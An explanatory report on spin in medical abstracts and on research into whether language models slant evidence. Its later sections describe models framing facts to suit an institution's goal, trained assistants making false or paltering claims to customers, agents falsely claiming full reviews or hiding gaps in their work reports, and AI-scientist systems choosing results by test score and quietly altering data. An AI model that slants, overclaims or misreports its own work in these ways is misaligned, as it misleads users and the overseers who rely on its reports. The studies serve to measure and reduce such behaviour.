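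Later counts have found similar rates in trials with nonsignificant results. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin in 57% of 93 abstracts about heart disease. MDedge reports spin in 56% of 116 psychiatry and psychology trials. Rates vary more among systematic reviews, which combine the results of earlier studies. *Spin in Abstracts of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses of Melanoma Therapies* found spin in 38% of 200 abstracts, while *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* found it in about 8%.

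The high figures for spin in medical abstracts come from trials that failed on their primary outcome, where authors have the most to gain from it, so they don't show that most medical abstracts contain spin. For ordinary randomised trials designed to show that one treatment is better, Chiu and colleagues found only two measurements for abstracts, 10% and 23%. Identifying spin also takes judgement. Most teams had at least two people assess each article and settle disagreements by discussion, but another team might settle them differently.

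### Do doctors and patients fall for it?

Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested whether spin changes experts' minds. They took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with nonsignificant primary results and rewrote each one without the spin, keeping it about as long as the original and masking the treatment's name. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians, many of whom had run trials themselves, to read an abstract with or without spin.

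The clinicians rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average was 3.6 for abstracts with spin and 2.9 for those without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*. The difference of 0.71 is modest, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate.

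The clinicians who read the versions with spin rated the trials less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1) and were more interested in reading the full article. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong but still rated the treatment higher, much as the guessers in the secret-number game guessed lower when senders stayed silent, but not low enough.

In a second trial, Kiyomi Shinohara and colleagues showed Japanese primary care doctors an abstract with or without an overstated conclusion, and found no clear difference in how beneficial the doctors thought the treatment was. This may be compatible with the 2014 finding, because Shinohara's team changed only the conclusion, whereas the 2014 rewriting could also restore missing results, as it did with the deaths in the breast cancer trial. Doctors may be better at discounting an overstated conclusion than at guessing what an abstract has left out.

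Patients appear easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin”*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran one experiment for each stage of research. They gave patients and carers news stories about drug studies, with or without spin, and asked how beneficial the treatment would be.

| Kind of study in the news story | Average rating with spin | Average rating without spin | Difference |
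|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory or animal research | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| Later randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 |

These differences are two to three times as large as the one among the cancer clinicians, but the materials were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that patients are more gullible than doctors. Still, spin could make laboratory research look as promising to patients as a late-stage trial.

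### Do language models fall for it?

People increasingly ask language models to summarise medical research, so a model that fails to discount spin could repeat it to readers who never see the abstract. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the same 30 pairs of cancer abstracts and the same questions that the clinicians had answered in 2014.

When asked whether an abstract contained spin, the models answered correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time, but a few weaker models gave the same answer for every abstract.

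Spin still influenced the models that could recognise it. When asked only how beneficial the treatment was, the models rated it 3.38 points higher on average in the versions with spin. All 22 models, including those best at spotting spin, showed a bigger gap than the clinicians did. The researchers then tried several ways of reminding the models about spin.

| Who rated the treatment | How much higher the rating was with spin |
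|---|---|
| Clinicians in the 2014 trial | 0.71 |
| Models asked only for a rating | 3.38 |
| Models also given their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Models also given the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models asked to look for spin and then rate the treatment, in one prompt | 1.14 |

Asking a model to check for spin just before it gave its rating removed about two-thirds of the gap. Oddly, this worked better than giving it the right answer. A model may use its knowledge of spin only when it is asked about spin. Similarly, many people in Enke's experiment knew that clues were missing but averaged the ones they could see.

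The gap between ratings with and without spin is an imperfect measure of gullibility. A reader who rated every treatment 5 would show no gap, but the ratings would be useless. The neutral abstracts also state that the treatment was "not more effective", so a careful reader should rate it low. In one example, GPT-4o Mini rated a treatment 3 without spin, which is reasonable for a failed trial, but mistakenly rated it 7 with spin.

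Spin also carried over into plain-language summaries. The 22 models summarised each abstract for a reader aged about ten. Three of the models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone, and their ratings were 2.5 to 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had spin. No human readers took part, so the test did not measure how far the summaries would sway a patient.

Yun and colleagues repeated the work on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to write the neutral versions. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, and checking for spin first helped less. Giving the models their own earlier verdicts did not help. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the gap may be a different size in current ones. The finding more likely to last is that a model's score on detecting spin poorly predicts how it will read an abstract when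 nobody mentions spin.

### Does anybody intend it?

Boutron and colleagues' definition of spin covers reporting strategies "whatever their motive", which is sensible because readers can rarely tell authors' motives from an article. Other documents occasionally reveal them. Chiu and colleagues describe internal company emails about the drug gabapentin. One had the subject line "spinning Serpell", referring to a study's lead investigator, and its writer asked how to make some unfavourable data "sound better than it looks on the graphs".

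Chiu and colleagues combined seven reports, covering 1,110 studies, and found almost no difference in spin between industry-funded studies and others. Industry studies were 1.08 times as likely to have spin, with a plausible range from 0.87 to 1.34. In the psychiatry and psychology trials, spin was more common in publicly funded research. Medical Xpress (2019) adds that only 10 of the 65 trials with spin had any industry funding, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the trials without spin had it. Companies may still spin their results for commercial reasons, but the comparison suggests that commercial interest isn't the main cause and that other researchers have their own reasons for spin.

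One reason for selective reporting is that positive results are easier to publish and do more for a career. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies never submitted the missing antidepressant trials or editors rejected them. The published record would look the same in either case, or if researchers had expected a rejection and never written the trials up. Some journals now accept or reject a study before anyone knows its results, which removes the incentive to favor positive results, whether for companies, editors or researchers.

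*Overstatements in abstract conclusions* (Shinohara, Suganuma and colleagues, 2017) found that a third of psychiatry abstracts claiming an effective treatment overstated the results. Overstatement was less common in trials with more than 300 patients and in the most influential journals. Possible explanations include stricter editors, better statisticians on the large trials, and the fact that a large trial is worth publishing whatever it finds.

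In Chiu and colleagues' review, a nonsignificant primary result was the only factor that several studies linked to spin. Carelessness alone probably wouldn't produce that pattern, since careless authors should understate good results about as often as they overstate bad ones. But the pattern doesn't show whether authors meant to mislead readers or believed what they wrote.

Two of the newer antidepressant trials show how difficult the distinction is. Both tested desvenlafaxine, and neither found a significant benefit. The company had planned to use one statistical method to account for patients who dropped out. The published article used another method, combined the two trials, and reported a significant benefit. Turner and colleagues calculated that combining the trials would not have produced a significant result without the change of method.

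The second method is respectable, and many statisticians prefer it, so the authors may have had a good reason to switch. But readers can't tell from the article whether the authors would also have switched if the planned analysis had succeeded. Davis's coin example raises the same question, whether the reporter would have mentioned the fourth toss if it had been a tail. Because of this uncertainty, the FDA holds companies to the analysis they chose in advance, even when a later choice might be just as good. The authors did report the separate, nonsignificant results of the two trials, but they left them out of the abstract and first gave them on the fifth page of the results section, which a preference for one statistical method hardly explains.

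## Do language models slant the evidence they present?

Researchers can test whether a language model's goal affects how it presents evidence by giving it the same evidence twice and changing only the goal. They can't have the desvenlafaxine article written again under different incentives to make the same comparison.

### Six facts, with and without a goal

*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 invented scenarios, 20 from each of eight areas such as finance, healthcare and law. In each scenario, someone has to make a decision, and an institution hopes they will choose a particular option. Three facts favour that option and three count against it. The researchers drafted the facts with GPT-5.5 and checked all 960 themselves.

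In one scenario, a family is choosing a health insurance plan. The neutral prompt asked the model for a short summary using only the facts provided. The other prompt told the model it was an enrolment specialist whose programme wanted more families to join the plan. Both prompts gave the same six facts in the same shuffled order, without marking which were favourable, and neither asked the model to mislead anyone.

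Both summaries of the plan included all six facts. The neutral one said that the family might have to pay up to $8,900 a year and that its costs would be hard to predict. The enrolment specialist's version said "just $8,900", put the plan's refusal to pay for most out-of-network care under the heading "Emergency safety net", and urged the family to enrol that day. The model also went beyond slant by adding a claim that was not among the facts, that this restriction kept premiums low.

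Giannouris and colleagues scored every summary on five measures. They call the first "selection", but "coverage" is less confusing here, because "selection" in the urn experiment meant picking the best items from a larger pool. The last column of the table gives the average score with a goal minus the average score without one, across 12 model configurations.

| Measure | Score for one summary | Average change with a goal |
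|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of the favourable facts included, minus share of the adverse facts included | +0.006 |
| Emphasis | (F − A) / (F + A), where F and A are the amounts of text spent on favourable and adverse facts | +0.056 |
| Ordering | Average over all pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact: 1 if the favourable fact comes first, ½ if they share a sentence, 0 if the adverse fact comes first | +0.106 |
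| Loss of numbers | 1 minus the share of the supplied numbers that the summary repeats | +0.016 |
| Framing | Average over the facts included: 1 for wording that helps the goal, 0 for neutral wording, −1 for wording that hurts it | +0.202 |

For ordering, the researchers used only pairs of facts that appeared in both summaries, so that a missing fact could not affect the score.

The models almost never left facts out, though having a goal more than tripled their omissions of adverse facts. With a goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the adverse ones, compared with 99.3% and 99.6% without one. They dropped about 85 of 5,760 adverse facts when they had a goal and about 23 when they didn't.

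Order and wording changed more. Three favourable and three adverse facts make nine pairs of one favourable and one adverse fact. When models had a goal, they put the favourable fact first in about one more of these pairs. Their framing shifted as much as if they had reworded one fact in five from neutral to favourable. A fact-checker with a list of the six facts would have found nothing wrong with most of these summaries.

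However, the high coverage is weak evidence that models don't cherry-pick. Six facts of about ten words each fit into a short summary, so the models never had to choose between them. In the urn experiment, senders misled the audience most when they had more evidence than they could show. A model that has to pick three facts out of 50 might cherry-pick much more, but JANUS does not test this.

### Which models, and on which subjects?

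The table shows six of the 12 configurations. "Thinking" means that the model reasoned at length before answering.

| Model | Emphasis | Ordering | Framing | Average of all five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.042 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.056 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.03 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.064 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, thinking | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.114 |
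| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.081 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.105 |

The other six configurations were versions of Qwen3, with averages from 0.067 to 0.094. All 12 shifted their framing towards the goal by more than chance would explain, and all but GPT-5.4 Mini did the same with ordering. Thinking increased the slant in DeepSeek and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 but reduced it in the 32-billion-parameter one. Larger models weren't reliably more neutral. The averages combine measures with different scales, so they give only a rough ranking. The researchers tested no Claude or Gemini models.

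The slant was strongest in scenarios about the media, the workplace and finance, and close to zero for most models in scenarios about law. Giannouris and colleagues suggest that legal subjects prompt a more cautious style, while models have been trained on plenty of persuasive writing about investments and company reorganisations. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and each area had only 20 scenarios.

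A small model, Qwen3-8B, scored the summaries. When the researchers checked 100 of its framing scores by hand, they agreed with 79. They also had a larger Llama model rescore the summaries from two of the tested models, and its scores showed a bigger framing effect for both.

The two prompts also differed in one unintended way, since only the neutral one told the model to stick to the facts provided. When the researchers removed that instruction and retested two models, the ordering effect shrank by about a quarter in one and a third in the other, while framing hardly changed.

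### Do people find the summaries misleading?

To check whether the scores matched human judgement, the researchers selected the 25 pairs of summaries with the highest slant scores and the 25 with the lowest. Two annotators read all 50 pairs along with the six facts, without knowing which summary in each pair had been written with the goal. For each pair, they chose which summary, if either, gave a better impression than the evidence justified.

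The annotators picked the summary with the goal as the more misleading one 56% of the time for high-scoring pairs and 14% for low-scoring ones. When asked which summary would do more to make a reader act as the institution wanted, they picked the one with the goal 80% of the time for high-scoring pairs and 50% for low-scoring ones. The scores therefore measure something that people notice. But there were only two annotators, and even for the most slanted pairs they often didn't find the summary with the goal more misleading. The figure for typical pairs is probably lower than 56%.

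Giannouris and colleagues also tested a safeguard on two small models. They left the goal in place and added an instruction to cover every fact without softening or amplifying any. The framing effect fell from 0.18 to 0.07 in Qwen3-8B and from 0.23 to 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-8B, the ordering effect reversed slightly, so that adverse facts came earlier than in the neutral summary.

The safeguard is only one sentence in the prompt, but an insurer that wants to sell the plan writes the prompt itself and has little reason to include a sentence that makes the summary less persuasive.

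### Does the wording change decisions?

The JANUS annotators judged summaries but did not act on them. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) studied people who made decisions with a model's help. It defines "rhetorical misalignment" as a model presenting information in a way that leads someone to a worse decision than a rational person would make from the same information.

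The study's 162 participants, who said they had medical training or clinical experience, answered sample questions from the American medical licensing exam. After each answer, they read an analysis by one of eight language models and could change their answer. On average across the models, participants changed 27.58% of their answers. The changes helped much more often than they hurt, with about 17% of all answers going from wrong to right and 2.81% from right to wrong. The rest of the changes were from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

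The 2.81% doesn't measure the harm done by wording, because the models' own answers were wrong in 35% of cases and no participants read the same information in plain wording for comparison. Among participants who started with the right answer, 10.3% abandoned it after reading an analysis that reached a wrong answer, and 5.6% did so after reading one that reached the right answer. A wrong recommendation can't explain the 5.6%, but some of those people may have changed their minds for reasons unrelated to the analysis.

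The participants' explanations give some hints. One had correctly decided that a patient's earwax needed no treatment because the patient could hear well, but switched to a wrong answer after the model wrote that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss. However, participants explained themselves only after seeing the correct answers. In 58.9% of the explanations that the researchers could classify, participants had deferred to the model as an expert, which they might have done however it had worded the analysis.

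Cheng and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of wording in a second experiment. They took analyses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke them into separate claims and rewrote the claims neutrally. Each of the eight models then presented these same claims in its own words, and two simulated readers chose an answer based on each version. Both readers were the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, but the researchers told one to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases. If the biased reader did worse than the rational one, they took this as a sign that the wording had misled it.

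When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the text, the rational reader was right 80.1% of the time and the biased reader 74.0%. When GPT-5.1 wrote it, the figures were 92.3% and 91.9%. None of the larger models produced a meaningful gap between the two readers.

This experiment is weak evidence about people. A reader instructed to be biased might do worse with any text, and the main results don't include the gap for the neutral version. The texts may also have differed in the information they contained. Wording alone shouldn't affect a rational reader, but the rational reader's accuracy ranged from 74.9% to 93.6% depending on which model wrote the text, so some models had probably lost or garbled some of the claims. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem and the Geneva survey of doctors are much better evidence that wording sways people. Cheng and colleagues add that models can help or mislead people who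 rely on them for a difficult decision, but don't establish how much of either effect is due to wording.

### Where does the slant come from?

In JANUS, the immediate cause of the slant was the goal in the prompt. But the researchers never told the models how to pursue that goal, so the models must have learned in training to put good news first and soften bad news.

One likely source of slant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. A rater who sees only the answer, like the reader of the drug leaflet, can't notice that it leaves out a fact she has never heard of. She may rate the answer higher because the omission makes it more cheerful.

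In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an imaginary shop to test whether language models slant evidence. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices, while the assistant may also know the features. They compared small Llama models in the assistant's role before and after training that rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. The title uses "bullshit" as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

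After the training, more than 80% of answers got the top rating. But when the assistant knew that the cheapest product lacked the feature, it claimed that the product had it 68% of the time, up from 12%. When it had no information about the feature, it made the same claim 85% of the time, up from 21%. Those claims were plain falsehoods or guesses, but paltering also rose, by 57.8%.

Paltering also became more harmful to customers after the training. Liang and colleagues estimated how much worse customers' choices were when an answer contained each kind of misleading language, holding the other kinds constant. The loss associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, making it the most harmful of the four kinds they studied, while the loss from unsupported claims stayed at about 0.5 to 0.6.

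The researchers estimated a model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question, and compared them with its claims to customers. They defined a "Bullshit Index" as 1 minus the absolute correlation between belief and claim. It is 0 if claims depend entirely on beliefs and 1 if they are unrelated. A habitual liar would score close to 0 because his claims still depend on what he believes. Training raised the index by 0.285, mainly because the models made positive claims even when they gave those claims a low probability, so the models hadn't simply become confused.

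This evidence is limited because the models were small and are now old, and the training rewarded immediate satisfaction, which current developers may handle differently. Outside the shop, paltering rose much less, by 7.9% in a broad set of advice scenarios and 4.1% on political questions. Another language model identified the paltering, and people who labelled a sample of answers barely agreed with one another, much like the people who rated news articles for context bias. The mechanism is still convincing, because raters, like the guessers without feedback in the secret-number game, usually don't find out the truth afterwards. Liang and several colleagues had earlier proposed showing raters a simulation of what happens after the customer buys the product, so that they could rate the answer with hindsight.

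Models also slant evidence when nobody has given them a goal. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a cautious finding about the people in a study into a broad claim about everybody, for example by changing "the drug was effective in these patients" to "the drug is effective". Several models did this in 26% to 73% of their summaries. The odds of such a claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by human experts.

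The drug company similarly misled its readers by leaving out that all its patients were heart-attack survivors. A model could make the same omission without trying to sell the drug. Asking the models to be accurate tended to make the overgeneralising worse in this study, whereas the specific instruction in JANUS reduced the slant. This might be because "do not soften any risk" specifies which facts to preserve and a request for accuracy doesn't. However, the two studies used different models and tasks.

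### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Slant that a model learned in training is harder to detect than slant caused by a goal in the prompt, because researchers can remove the goal and compare the results, but they have no neutral version of the same model. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) address this by asking a model for the same thing about two opposing subjects.

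In one reported example, GPT-5.5 was asked to criticise Christianity and wrote a long list of harms, blaming many of them on the religion and its institutions. When asked to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack, offered a narrower critique and blamed the harms mostly on particular governments and movements. Either answer might seem reasonable by itself, so a reader has to compare them to see the slant.

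Phan and colleagues built a test from 50 such pairs, including gun control and gun rights, and Obama and Reagan. A judge model scores each pair for consistent framing, using a list of 38 techniques that includes cherry-picking and missing context. It also scores how helpful the answers are, because a model could otherwise look balanced by hedging on everything.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. For the framing part, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. They rewarded the model most for an answer halfway between the two, and multiplied the reward by a helpfulness score so that an empty answer earned nothing.

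| Model | Consistent framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model had an advantage over the others because its training used the same list of techniques as the test. But it also improved from 82% to 98% on an independent Anthropic test of whether a model helps both sides equally, where the best of the other models scored 91%. Instructions alone did less than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's prompt for even-handedness, the framing became more consistent, but the answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

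This training teaches models to treat both sides symmetrically, which isn't always accurate. If the evidence favours one side, an answer halfway between two partisan ones will mislead readers, as the fair-minded journalist did in the tobacco model. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only contested questions, not points of consensus. They also warn that the midpoint will be off-centre if one partisan answer is more extreme than the other.

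The idea could extend beyond politics. Phan and colleagues suggest using it against flattery, with an exaggeratedly agreeable answer and a contrary one. A developer might do the same for product summaries, with one version written as a salesman would and another as a rival would, although no study has tested this.

### What developers forbid and what they measure

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules against misleading people with true statements. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude models should almost never deceive anyone. This includes deliberately creating a false impression through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude may choose what to emphasise, for example to be kind, as long as it doesn't mislead. It should also volunteer relevant information by default, though considerations such as a company's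 legitimate business reasons can outweigh this. These rules apply only to sincere statements, so writing a persuasive essay requested by a user doesn't break them.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells its models not to mislead users by making false statements or deliberately withholding information that would materially change a user's understanding. A user can waive this rule, but a company that builds a product on the model can't. The rule is broader than the American securities rule in *Macquarie* because it covers pure omissions as well as half-truths. OpenAI also tells its models not to use selective emphasis or leave out viewpoints to steer users towards the models' own agenda.

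JANUS gave models the goal in the kind of message a company would use to set up a product, so OpenAI's rule should have taken priority over that goal. GPT-5.4 kept nearly all the facts but shifted their framing about as much as the average model did. Friendlier wording breaks the rule only if it misleads somebody, and the human check suggests that some of these summaries would mislead readers, though many would not.

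It is harder to tell how closely developers check for this. They publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's definition of honesty there includes not creating false impressions through framing, omission or technically true statements. But the tests the summary describes check whether the model invents facts or inputs, and whether it resists false premises and pressure to back down. A model could pass all of them and still write a misleading leaflet like the drug company's. Developers pay more attention to political slant. Anthropic has its test of even-handedness, and Phan and colleagues mention an OpenAI test that scores single answers for five kinds of political bias.

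### Does deception need intent?

Both companies' rules apply only to deliberate attempts to mislead. If a model can't do anything deliberately, a slanted summary breaks neither rule, however many people it misleads.

Researchers have mostly avoided or redefined the question of what a model believes or wants. Giannouris and colleagues make no claim about either and measure only how a model's summaries change. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, a test of deception in AI agents, define deception as misrepresenting a situation in pursuit of a goal, but they judge it entirely from behaviour. Their prompts and tools give the agent the relevant facts, so a false report is unlikely to come from ignorance. Liang and colleagues go further, arguing that a model has an "effective intent" (the outcomes its behaviour favours) and an "effective belief" (how it represents reality), and that these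 are enough for bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense.

Shi and colleagues' test for strategic deception is stricter, because it requires evidence of the model's objective and of why the model chose its words. JANUS provides evidence about the objective, because the same model wrote differently when it had one. The shop experiment shows that a model can make a claim while giving it a low probability, which suggests that the model isn't just mistaken. Neither shows that a model represents the false conclusion the reader will draw. The model in the insurance example may have written "just $8,900" because enrolment specialists write that way, without representing the family's beliefs.

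Researchers could test this by telling the model that the family has already read all six facts and knows what they mean. A model that was merely imitating sales language would probably still write "just $8,900", but one that chose its words for their effect on the family's beliefs would have less reason to.

The remedy for slanted summaries depends on whether the model intends to mislead, although the effect on the reader is the same either way. If a model slants evidence out of habit, a clear instruction or better training may be enough, as the results from JANUS and consistency training suggest. A model that misled people strategically might behave well whenever it could tell it was being tested, so good results on the same tests would be less reassuring.

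The company using the model can also be a deceiver. If it tells a model to increase enrolment, sees it write "just $8,900" and sends the summary to families anyway, the company has an intention of its own and is in much the same position as one that hires one of Lippmann's press agents.

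## Do AI agents report their own work selectively?

The models in the insurance example received six facts, and anyone with the same six could check the summary against them. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps with tools and then reports on what it did, so it produces much of its own evidence. It decides which files to open and which tests to run, chooses among the results, and writes the report that people rely on. A drug company would divide those jobs among doctors, statisticians and copywriters. An agent can also produce more results to choose from much more easily than a drug company can, because another analysis takes only a few more lines of code, while a sixth trial requires recruiting patients.

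Agents are easier to study than companies in one respect, because the software that runs an agent can record every command and its output. Researchers can compare the agent's report with that log, much as Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with the FDA's files.

### What agents leave out about their work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, made this comparison for 12 models. They set five tasks that required an agent to review a large set of files, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting 240 mathematical proofs. In the prompts, they asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review and put no pressure on them to hide anything. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

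A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Limited memory doesn't explain this for the eight commercial models, since each could have held all of a task's files in its working memory at once.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agents' reports with the lists of unread files. It classified 80.4% of the incomplete runs as misleading, with rates from 59% to 96% depending on the agent's model. In 52.8% of incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a full review. In another 27.5%, it made no such claim but didn't disclose the gap, and only these runs are selective disclosure.

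| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Left the gap undisclosed | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 17.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |
| All 12 models | 774 of 1,140 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |

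Grok-4.6's reports misled in 76% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59% for Claude Opus 5. It usually misled by leaving out what it hadn't done, so a test that looked only for false statements would make it seem the most honest of these models by a wide margin.

GPT-5.6-terra was checking whether a payments service was ready for release, and it reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but an agent can list and compile a file without seeing what is in it, and GPT-5.6-terra had never opened 85 of the modules. A reader would naturally assume that it had read them all. Gemini 3.1 Pro similarly wrote that it had "cross-checked" 240 proofs after opening 21. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 made an explicitly false claim, saying it had read all 240 in full when it had opened one.

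The unread files sometimes mattered, because the researchers had planted defects in each set of files, such as a service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents that had covered every file missed 32% of the defects. Those that didn't disclose a gap missed 42%, and those that falsely claimed a full review missed 58%. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, partly because many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were hard to find, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

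Smyth and colleagues ran a further 1,200 trials with six of the models, in which they either required or forbade the agent to delegate reading to other agents. When delegation was required rather than forbidden, incomplete reviews fell from 342 in 600 runs to 195, and false claims of a full review fell from 207 to 98. Undisclosed gaps, however, rose from 69 to 85. The two kinds of misleading report combined fell by only a third, so a developer who tracked only false claims, which fell by about half, would have overestimated the improvement.

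These rates come from unusually demanding tasks, designed to stress thorough review partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They don't show that agents skip files in two-thirds of everyday jobs. The split between false claims and undisclosed gaps is less certain than the total. When the researchers had the judge repeat its verdicts, it gave the same verdict every time on 91% of runs, and most of its disagreements were about which of those two labels applied. Repetition also can't reveal a mistake that the judge makes every time.

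Training may reward misleading reports, as it may reward slanted answers to users, because an honest "I read 74 of the 240 proofs" could score lower than a vague claim to have checked them. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this, but OpenAI blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI reported reducing these claims by giving the model impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 94% of their incomplete runs. Perhaps learning to admit that a task is impossible doesn't teach a model to admit that it stopped halfway through a tedious one.

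### Reports from real projects

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found problems in reports written for working programmers too. The study sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. It took one report from each session where possible, excluded unsuitable ones, and checked the remaining 435 against the logs. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the log contradicted or didn't support.

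This figure doesn't count omissions. An agent that accurately described the successful half of a job and never mentioned the other half would have passed. The figure therefore measures something closer to the false claims in the previous study (52.8%) than to the undisclosed gaps (27.5%), though the tasks and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

The individual cases still show how genuine evidence can support a false conclusion. In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues classified 339 faulty claims that agents had conceded after a user challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, sometimes alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded its code and reported "Done", but had sent the code to the wrong place. Another pushed a fix to a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy",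 based on a real health check of the old version.

In a third case, the agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed only that the program had checked 236 files, but the agent reported "All clean." A later check found a formatting error. The agent had filtered its own evidence before reading it, so it may have been no better informed than the copywriter who received two trial reports out of five.

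Yang and colleagues present the 37% figure as a description of these 435 reports, not as an estimate for the whole collection. The sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to log their work, so they exclude companies' private code and overrepresent early adopters. Developers who abandoned a session may have left no log. Because the researchers took one report per session, a report from a long session was less likely to enter the sample. The researchers couldn't settle some claims from the records but kept those reports in the total, which may make the figure too low. One author labelled the reports and another verified the labels, so the two judgments weren't independent.

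### Picking the result that scored best

An agent that does research can also mislead by choosing which result to report. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two "AI scientist" systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both use language models to take a machine learning project from an idea through experiments to a written paper.

Researchers in that field normally divide their data into three parts. They train a method on the first, compare versions of it on the second (the validation set), and use the third (the test set) only once, to measure how well the chosen version works on new data. If they choose the version with the best test score, that score is no longer a fair measure. Suppose five methods are each right 70% of the time, and a researcher tries each on 100 test questions. If the methods' errors are independent, the best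 of the five scores will average about 75% through luck alone.

To see whether the systems chose this way, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five completed experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have chosen the same experiment in both versions. The table shows the choices in 200 trials of each version.

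| Experiment chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems favored results with better test scores, and The AI Scientist v2 did so much more strongly. A reader of the finished paper would see a genuine test score but could not tell that the system had chosen it over others because it was better.

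The systems also sometimes changed the data without disclosing it. In another experiment, the researchers deliberately made 20% or 30% of the test answers wrong, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those three runs and two others, it had used a small part of the data or made up new data, and it didn't always disclose this in its papers. Agent Laboratory made the same kinds of changes in two runs and disclosed them in neither.

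But the systems' odd choices didn't always make their results look better. Neither system trained its methods on the test data. When two equally good measures of success gave different results, the systems' choices depended on which measure the prompt listed first and showed no clear preference for the more favourable one. Agent Laboratory mostly picked the first four datasets in the list. The AI Scientist v2, however, chose from the easiest fifth of datasets 47% of the time when it could see other methods' best scores on them, compared with 18% when it couldn't. Someone who saw only the papers could easily mistake the arbitrary choices for cherry-picking.

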